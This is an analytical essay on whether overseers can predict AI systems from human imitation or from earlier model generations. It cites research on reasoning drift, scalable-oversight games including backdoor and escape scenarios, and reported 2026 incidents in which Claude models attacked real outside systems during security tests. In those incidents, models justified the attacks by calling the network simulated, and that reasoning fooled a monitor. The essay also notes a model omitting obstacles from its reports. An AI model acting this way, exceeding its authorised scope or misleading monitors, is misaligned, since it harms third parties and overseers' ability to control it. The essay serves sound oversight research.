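A model trained to predict people won't necessarily learn every ability that perfect prediction would require. Christiano replied with the example of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the games without learning anything impressive. He considered it an open question whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict people or *by* predicting them. For example, a model can guess how a news story will end from patterns it has found in the news, or it can predict what a careful person would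 write while thinking the story through and adopt that person's conclusion. An overseer would recognise the careful person's steps but might not recognise the patterns.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, people are predictors of their next sensory input. Nobody would try to predict a colleague's decisions from that fact alone, and we learn equally little about how a model reaches a decision from knowing that it was trained to predict text.

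A model with superhuman abilities could also look quite ordinary. Even if it could factor enormous numbers, it would still write the factors in the format used by the author whose text it was continuing. It would also reproduce that author's mistakes if it could predict them. An overseer who judged the model's ability by its writing would underestimate it.

### Rewarding results

Outcome-based reinforcement learning weakens the first premise more directly, because it makes successful strategies more common whether or not people use them. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If π₀(s) is the probability that the starting model tries strategy s, r(s) is how often s succeeds, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trade-off gives each strategy a probability

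π(s) ∝ π₀(s) · exp(r(s)/β).

Suppose people nearly always approach a problem in a way that works 20% of the time. An alternative always works, but the starting model tries it only once in 10,000 attempts. With the penalty β set to 0.1, training raises the alternative's share from 0.01% to 23%. With β = 0.05, the share rises to 99.9%. Halving the penalty would therefore cut the accuracy of an overseer who expected the usual human approach from about 77% to about 0.1%.

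This can happen only if the model produces the alternative by chance at least occasionally. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites conflicting research on how far training goes beyond what the model already does. Some researchers find that it only draws out reasoning patterns the model already had, while others find that models develop new behaviour when the task is new to them.

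The best-known example of an unfamiliar choice comes from the board game Go. Part of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its move 37 in the second game struck commentators as strange, perhaps a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose it. AlphaGo played the move because its search rated it highly, and it won the game.

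So even a nearly perfect predictor of human players would have missed that move. It would have predicted many of AlphaGo's other moves well, because a professional might also have played them. Humans sometimes play improbable moves too. In the fourth game, which Lee won, he played a move that AlphaGo had rated about equally unlikely.

AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program, also learned Go without human games. Yudkowsky cites it in item 1 of MIRI's list to argue against the idea that AI would get stuck at human level once it had nothing more to learn from people. He notes that it took about a day to surpass everything people had learned about Go. DeepMind compared an earlier self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, with a network trained on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within a day of training.

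Language models are more like AlphaGo than AlphaZero, since they start from human behaviour. Go suits reinforcement learning because it has an exact score and allows unlimited, easy practice, but most of the work language models do lacks these features. Mathematics and programming come closest, so an overseer should most expect actions in those areas to be unfamiliar, as AlphaGo's move 37 was.

### Reasoning text that drifts away from English

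If training on results can make a model's actions less human, it might do the same to its reasoning text. Users already complain about the odd prose of AI agents. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge.

They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = E[ln(P(z, y | x)/π(z, y | x))],

where P is the probability that people would write the reasoning z and the answer y to a question x, π is the model's probability of writing the same thing, and the average is over what people write. The drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and large if the model hardly ever writes things that people often write.

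Sullivan and Koller prove that imitation training keeps this drift below a fixed limit, because it ties the reasoning to a fixed set of examples. Training that rewards only correct answers sets no such limit, because it doesn't constrain the reasoning. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest score a model could reach, and they infer that developers can't keep the reasoning of the most capable models readable without losing performance.

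That inference goes too far, because their definition also counts being right as drift. Say people answer a question correctly 20% of the time. For a model that answers it correctly 99% of the time, the answers alone contribute

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.01) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.99) ≈ 3.2.

At 99.9% they contribute 5.0, and the figure grows without limit as the model becomes more reliable, no matter how plain its English is. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model wrote what people typically write about a hard problem and then gave the right answer, its words would have changed meaning. But it could write the correct derivations that a few people produce, and an overseer could read those.

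Their experiments give more direct evidence. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, once by rewarding correct answers and once by imitating worked solutions. They then showed part of each model's reasoning, without the question, to three other models, which had to guess the answer it would give. This is a small test of prediction as well as of readability. A negative gap in the table means that the other models did worse with the reasoning from reward training:

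| Model | Accuracy before training | After reward training | After imitation training | Readability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The gap is the area between two curves, so it doesn't translate into a percentage of answers. The gap stayed about the same when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of similar accuracy.

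They explain the exception by saying that Qwen could already do most of the problems and improved largely by learning to stop once it had answered, while Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and their language changed as they did. This is plausible, but Qwen was also the largest and most accurate of the three, and one exception isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The two models that drifted were also harder to read for copies of themselves that had gone through the same reward training with different random choices. Each copy had apparently drifted in a different direction.

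For larger models, illegibility scores depend on how the model is run. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models and found that DeepSeek R1 and two others often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then answered in coherent prose. Claude models were more readable. R1's average illegibility score was 4.30, and 29.4% of its chains scored above 7. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeats the R1 test with the same code but a different hosting company, and reports an average of 2.30 and no chain above 5. Much of R1's apparent drift from readable reasoning may therefore have come from the hosting.

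It is also unclear whether the strange text helps models reach their answers. According to Jose's own summary, accuracy fell sharply when a model could use only the readable parts of its reasoning, but less readable reasoning wasn't associated with better answers across repeated attempts at the same question. Reinforcement learning probably pushes some models' reasoning away from ordinary language, but the evidence doesn't support a reliable estimate of how far.

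### Four incidents in 2026

All of this research uses games or exercises. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems during security tests. These incidents are better evidence of whether an overseer who expected human-like conduct would be surprised.

Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a machine belonging to a fictional organisation. The instructions said there was no internet access, but somebody had configured the tests wrongly and there was. The instructions also didn't list which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic's September assessment covers four models and seven runs:

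| Model | What it did | How it described the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed | A simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down | A sealed replica of the internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | A real company that was part of the exercise |
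| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after failing to end a task it couldn't complete | Machines set up for the exercise |

Only two of the four models reasoned that the internet was simulated. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real and assumed it had permission. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up, found that the command for doing so didn't work, and tried seven more times during the run.

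Much of this behaviour is recognisably human. People explain away evidence that would force them to abandon a long piece of work, and a careless security tester could easily confuse two companies with similar names. Someone could have predicted roughly this kind of trouble by thinking about how an overworked contractor might behave with vague instructions and no way to hand the job back.

The details are much less familiar. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about 1% of the time. A reminder about which systems were in scope also lost its effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. A person might ignore such an instruction, but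 an overseer wouldn't expect its effect to fade that much within three turns.

The overseer also would not have known which facts would make a model stop. Anthropic edited the record at the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test in about 45% of them. Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded to being told it lacked permission. A notice that access was forbidden cut how often it kept engaging with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. Evidence that the company was a long-established business made no difference.

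An overseer who always predicted that the model would stay within the exercise would still have been right nearly every time, but would have missed every case that mattered. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents, which the later assessment counts as six runs, among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one run in 23,500. The company found the fourth incident in August, among records that its first search had missed. A later search of some 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

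Anthropic's own testing before release didn't anticipate the incidents either. The company had never tried a security exercise that combined mixed signs of reality with no permitted solution. It has since built a simulated version and run each model 150 times:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
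| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

These percentages probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models that caused harm also produced text calling something about the situation fake, which was correct in this case. But all five models learned from human text, and their rates range from 12% to 82%. An overseer therefore can't predict which of these rates to expect just from knowing that a model has imitated people.

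Differences in later training probably explain some of the range. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on impossible tasks, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. It released a version without this training because employees found it more usable, and now considers that decision a mistake. Anthropic also trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in a way that encouraged it to exploit flaws in its tasks. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, that variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models did.

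Anthropic also suggests that models may be quick to conclude they are in a simulation because so much of their training took place in one. No human contractor has that background, so an overseer who knew about it might have foreseen Mythos 5's excuse more easily than one who asked what a person would do. However, the company hasn't found a definite root cause, and the rate of biased reasoning didn't rise during reinforcement learning.

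### Familiar style and familiar choices

Mythos 5's reasoning mostly sounds like a person thinking aloud. At one point it noticed that the site "smells like the REAL internet". It then wrote that publishing the package there for real would be wrong, and decided, fairly confidently, that the internet was simulated. A reader could easily take this for the thinking of a conscientious colleague who had considered the risk.

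In July, Anthropic said the models had carried out the attacks because they believed their targets were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning. In September, it wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs on that basis alone.

The reasoning also misled an automated monitor. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the record, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's familiar-sounding argument that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

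Hiding the reasoning from the monitor wouldn't have worked in every case. The internal research model's actions looked like an ordinary exercise, and the same monitor flagged none of them. It caught the model only because the model eventually recognised a real company and wrote about the harm it had done.

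## Whether small steps in capability keep overseers close enough

Overseers can also predict a new model's behavior by studying the model it replaces. After the incidents of summer 2026, anyone overseeing a successor to Claude Mythos 5 knows to check whether it also reasons its way into treating a real network as a simulation. If each generation is only somewhat more capable than the last, overseers might never face a system far more capable than they are. They could learn one system's habits and use that knowledge, and perhaps the system itself, to judge the next.

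The argument needs four premises:

1. Each new system is only somewhat more capable than one that people have already studied.
2. It behaves much like that earlier system, or differs in ways that overseers can detect.
3. The earlier system can help examine the new one and will report honestly what it finds.
4. Overseers have enough time between systems to do all this.

Vinge's Principle doesn't contradict any of them, because it rules out only predicting a better player's moves exactly. A grandmaster slightly weaker than the world champion will still guess many of the champion's moves.

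### Christiano's case for gradual change

In item 12 of MIRI's list, Yudkowsky argues that operating at a high level of intelligence is drastically different from operating at a lower one, so good behaviour learned at the lower level may not carry over. Christiano replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that no foreseeable way of building AI requires developers to train a system at a low level and then trust it at a far higher one, because they keep training it as its intelligence gradually increases.

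Christiano also doubts that an AI could hide a large ability until it was ready to use it. Developers constantly train their systems to do things that look impressive, which works against any system that holds back. By the time an AI can design molecular machines, he expects people to have seen an earlier one do something slightly less impressive.

This is a good reason to expect warning of new abilities, but a weaker reason to expect warning of new behaviour. Seeing a model's full programming skill in training doesn't show overseers what it would do with a password someone had left exposed.

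Overseers may not have much time on Christiano's view either, since he sees no strong technical barrier around human level and expects a fairly short interval between weak AI systems and very strong ones. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes a precedent in the board game Go, where programs took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Each version may have been only a little better than the one before, but the whole period in which programs and professionals were evenly matched still fit within that year.

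### Whether a supervising AI would fall behind

In December 2022 Christiano discussed the third premise with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. They considered a simple design in which one network has two jobs. As a planner, it proposes actions and earns a reward if people approve of the likely consequences. As a supervisor, it answers people's questions about those plans, such as how turning on a machine will affect the temperature in a room. It earns a reward if people judge its answers accurate, and they can question it further before deciding.

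Alfour asked what would happen if the supervisor could judge plans that extend a day ahead and the planner then learned to plan years ahead. The planner might propose a plan that would end in disaster three years later, and the supervisor and its human users would approve it.

Christiano objected that this story leaves out how the planner learned to look further ahead. The planner might have used deduction or strung many short predictions together, but either way the same learning should improve the supervisor's answers. Alfour suggested that the planner might search the internet for techniques and try them until one worked. Christiano answered that the supervisor would learn from the same searches and results.

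This reply is convincing about ability, but the supervisor also has to tell people what the network knows. Christiano said that his research concentrated on this problem, in which the planner implicitly understands something about a plan's consequences but the supervisor doesn't use it in its answers. Because people score the answers, training will favour a convincing answer over a true one whenever people can't tell them apart. So the supervisor may keep up with the planner in every generation while both get further ahead of the people who have to rely on the supervisor's answers.

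Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a weak AI could read a stronger one's thoughts. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that an AI clever enough to do this would itself be dangerous and unlikely to do exactly what its makers asked. They call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since people would need to read that AI's thoughts before they could trust it.

In the gradual-steps argument, people would avoid the problem by using a reader that they have already examined and that is slightly weaker than the new system. The reader could replay the same moment many times and look at the new system's activations, and checking a plan is often easier than producing one. How much these advantages help depends on how much weaker the reader is.

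### A small gain that changes what pays

A small gain in ability can also produce a large change in behaviour, which would break the second premise even if the first were true. Imagine a system that gains 1 if it deceives its overseer, loses 1 if the overseer catches it, and gets 0 for behaving well. If p is its chance of succeeding, an attempt is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive only when p is above 0.5. A generation with a 48% chance of success would never try. The next generation, with a 52% chance, would try every time. Overseers who had studied the first one would have seen only good behaviour.

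In his list, Yudkowsky treats this leap from safe to dangerous capability as a central difficulty. Developers can train and test a system only where they would survive its failures, but they then have to rely on it where they might not. He has since written that developers won't solve the problem by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe and hoping their behaviour will hold at dangerous levels of capability.

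Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn something beforehand. He also accepts that behaviour might change suddenly. In the discussion with Alfour, he said researchers might see similar AI systems change abruptly in the laboratory when overpowering the overseer starts to benefit them. Researchers could look for this by giving a weak model an even weaker overseer that it can overpower.

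That experiment would give overseers warning of a change they couldn't have found by watching the model in ordinary use. It works less well if the model recognises the test, as models in 2026 often do. But real models are much less calculating than the one in the example. They have cheated in plain view when they had little to gain, so overseers have had more warning than they would in the example.

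### Odds at different gaps

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, turns a gap in ability into a chance of winning. If the weaker side is d points behind, its chance is

p = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

| Gap in points | Weaker side's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

With a 100-point gap, an overseer would have a real chance of catching a system that was trying to deceive them, but with an 800-point gap they would almost always fail.

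According to *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a competitor gains exactly 400 points by making ten independent attempts instead of one. If one side makes ten attempts and an equally able side makes one, each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten wins with probability 10/11, or 91%. An overseer 400 points behind might therefore catch up by inspecting a plan ten times, provided the inspections are independent and the overseer can tell which of them is right. Ten copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same things.

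### Guards and Houdinis

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how language models of different ability perform as overseers. They call the overseer the Guard and the system trying to get past it the Houdini. In each game, models played both roles and received a separate rating for each. The researchers measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two models' answers.

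The team then estimated how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini with 400 more points of general ability:

| Game | What happens | Guard's estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify and vote out one secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A monitor looks for a hidden flaw that a model put in a program | 10.0% |
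| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is no better than the others, since a judge who guesses is right half the time.

These rates already assume that the Guard uses the best number of intermediate overseers. The team calculated them from lines fitted to the ratings, because it played only single games and never ran a chain of models. In Backdoor Code, the strongest Houdinis succeeded little more than 50% of the time against even the weakest Guards, so the 10% figure presumably depends on extending the lines beyond the models tested.

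The effect of ability on each side is more encouraging. In Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped the Guards but hardly helped the Houdinis. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the villagers improved faster. Ability helped the Houdini more only in Backdoor Code, where stronger models were better at writing a flaw that worked but no better at hiding it.

Engels and colleagues told the models to misbehave and had them act out the escape in a story. A story is much easier to arrange than a real escape, but may not resemble one. They also treated the steps as separate games, although a mistake at one step could make mistakes at the next more likely.

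In some tasks, the capability gap between overseer and AI stops mattering. The team tried their method on a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the count to 1 can then bring it to 6, 11, 16 and 21 by answering each move with the number that makes the two moves add up to 5. Models' ratings rose with general ability, then levelled off once they had found this strategy. An overseer who knows this strategy can name the winning moves of any opponent, however intelligent. More inspection tasks like this would help overseers, and a machine check of a mathematical proof comes close.

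### A chain of inspections

If people can't judge a very capable system directly, they might judge it through a chain of models. They examine one model, that model helps them examine a slightly stronger one, and so on. This works only if every model keeps some property that the next inspection depends on, such as honestly reporting what it finds.

If each hand-over preserves that property with a probability of 0.95, ten hand-overs preserve it with a probability of

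0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The calculation assumes that the hand-overs are independent. If they all relied on one training method with one possible flaw, failures would tend to occur together, and the chance that all ten succeeded would be higher than 60%. It would be 95% in the extreme case where either all ten fail or none does. The chance would be lower than 60% if the models became harder to inspect as they became more capable.

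Correcting mistakes between steps could help a great deal. If people find and repair 80% of the failures before going on, the loss at each step falls from 5% to 1%, and the probability that the chain holds is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If they repair only 20%, it is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. To get the higher figure, people need a way of finding failures that doesn't depend on the model, because a model that has stopped reporting honestly won't help them discover that.

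Taking smaller steps doesn't always help. If n equal steps cover a gap of 800 points, and the inspector would have an advantage of a points against an equally able opponent, the chance that every inspection succeeds is

[1/(1 + 10^((800/n − a)/400))]ⁿ.

| Number of steps | No advantage for the inspector (a = 0) | 400-point advantage (a = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
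| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

Smaller steps in capability make each inspection easier, but they require more inspections, and all of them have to succeed. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when, between two equally able systems, catching something is as easy as hiding it. Small steps help only if catching is easier. Even when it is much easier, the chain of inspections in the example fails two times out of three.

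These odds apply to a system that is trying to get past every inspector. A system with no such aim might pass through the chain safely even if the inspections were weak, so the calculation measures how much assurance the chain provides, not how likely disaster is.

### Predicting one generation from the last

Anthropic relies on the second premise in its case for safety. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe, hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones. The report lists as a limitation the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

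Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is reluctant to extrapolate from current models to future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but says he is still very worried about alignment in the future.

The evidence on hacking ability gives some support to that caution. AISI tests how well models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and estimates how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this time was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. That raises the expected growth over a year from 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) to 5.9 times (2^(12/4.7)).

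Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially beat both trends. AISI puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. About half a year later, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and did so every time. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes

log₂(480/16) ≈ 4.9 doublings,

which should have taken almost two years at 4.7 months each. The comparison is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 was not Anthropic's largest model, six tasks is a small number, and AISI has timed few experts on them.

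Even another version of the same model showed a surprising capability. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a saved state) of Mythos Preview. It completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen tests of hacking ability and finds that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. This is a smaller jump than Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) suggest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* when they write that Anthropic "stumbled upon" hacking ability on the level of a nation state. An overseer who had planned for the trend would have faced Mythos Preview's abilities about half a year early, which is serious but is not the drastic leap that Yudkowsky's argument describes.

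Behaviour has also changed suddenly, sometimes for the better. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Anyone who expected the same rate from the newer model would have overestimated it more than twelvefold.

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released some weeks before Mythos 5.2, would have been a much better guide, with a rate of 3.3%. Models that a company trains around the same time with similar methods may share more habits than successive models with the same name, though one pair of models isn't enough to establish this. Mythos 5.2 may also behave better partly because it thinks it's being tested. It voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its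 behaviour in real use harder to predict.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to the system card that thezvi quotes, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more awareness of being tested. OpenAI also noticed that the model had become easier to talk into fulfilling high-risk requests, and adjusted when it refuses. Small steps are supposed to help in roughly this way, by letting developers compare a new system to a familiar one and fix some of the differences. But the previous step, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, had brought large jumps in the ability to solve problems without written reasoning and to control the reasoning text.

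### Safe because not yet capable

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. Their best guess in October was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

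Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

The reason for judging a model's risk low matters more for predicting later models than the conclusion itself. If overseers had found that a model was safe because of its aims or training, they could look for the same aims in its successor. But if it was safe mainly because it couldn't do enough harm, each gain in ability weakens the assurance. Overseers would then have to start again with the next generation, knowing only that earlier models hadn't caused a catastrophe when they were less able to.

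### The time between steps

The review appeared on 20 October, 97 days after 15 July, the latest date that Anthropic's report covers. If hacking tasks double in length every 4.7 months, they become about 1.6 times as long in 97 days. A review can still be useful after such a delay, but this one didn't cover Anthropic's newest models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic therefore had at least one newer model and probably two.

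Warnings can arrive late for the same reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but it published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the July date it considered.

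METR also spent 11 weeks investigating the pace of research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

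Outsiders can't easily check the finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details could give others a roadmap for going faster.

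Faster progress doesn't contradict the first premise, because growth can be perfectly smooth and still leave no time. Christiano has used a hyperbola as a model of AI progress, in which capability x at time t is

x(t) = 1/(T − t),

and grows without limit as t approaches T. Take T to be 12 months away. Capability doubles after 6 months, again after 3 more, again after another 1.5, and so on. Overseers who need three months to study each doubling would keep up with the first two and fall behind on every one after that, although the curve never jumps. Real growth would hit some limit before T, but perhaps not before the overseers had fallen behind.

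Overseers could also work faster with AI's help. Christiano argued in 2022 that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research too. This is plausible for work such as running tests and searching records, but less certain where people have to judge the results. It also depends on models performing as well on safety work as on other work, and GPT-6 Astra performed worse on safety work.

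The number of hand-overs a year matters as well as the time available for each. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring how long control would last by its half-life, the time after which the chance of having kept it falls to 50%. With a 5% chance of losing control at each hand-over, that takes

ln 0.5/ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 hand-overs.

A company that introduced a new model every six weeks would reach that point in about 19 months. If it introduced one every six months, it would take nearly seven years. This comparison holds only if each step is the same size, so the company would have to slow development itself to gain the extra time. If it only released models less often, it would have fewer hand-overs but a larger gap at each one, and the people using its unreleased models would still face the intermediate steps.

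Companies can give overseers more time by delaying a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He estimates that Anthropic lost a significant part of its lead of several months by waiting.

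In November 2026 Christiano said companies should probably slow down now. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he warns that systems "so much more capable than those we have today" could arrive within six to twelve months. He thinks building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make the chance of an AI takeover roughly 50%. These views are compatible with his earlier case for gradual change, since he never claimed the steps would be slow. But an overseer who relies on that case needs several months to study each system, and Christiano now doubts overseers will have that long unless companies slow down.
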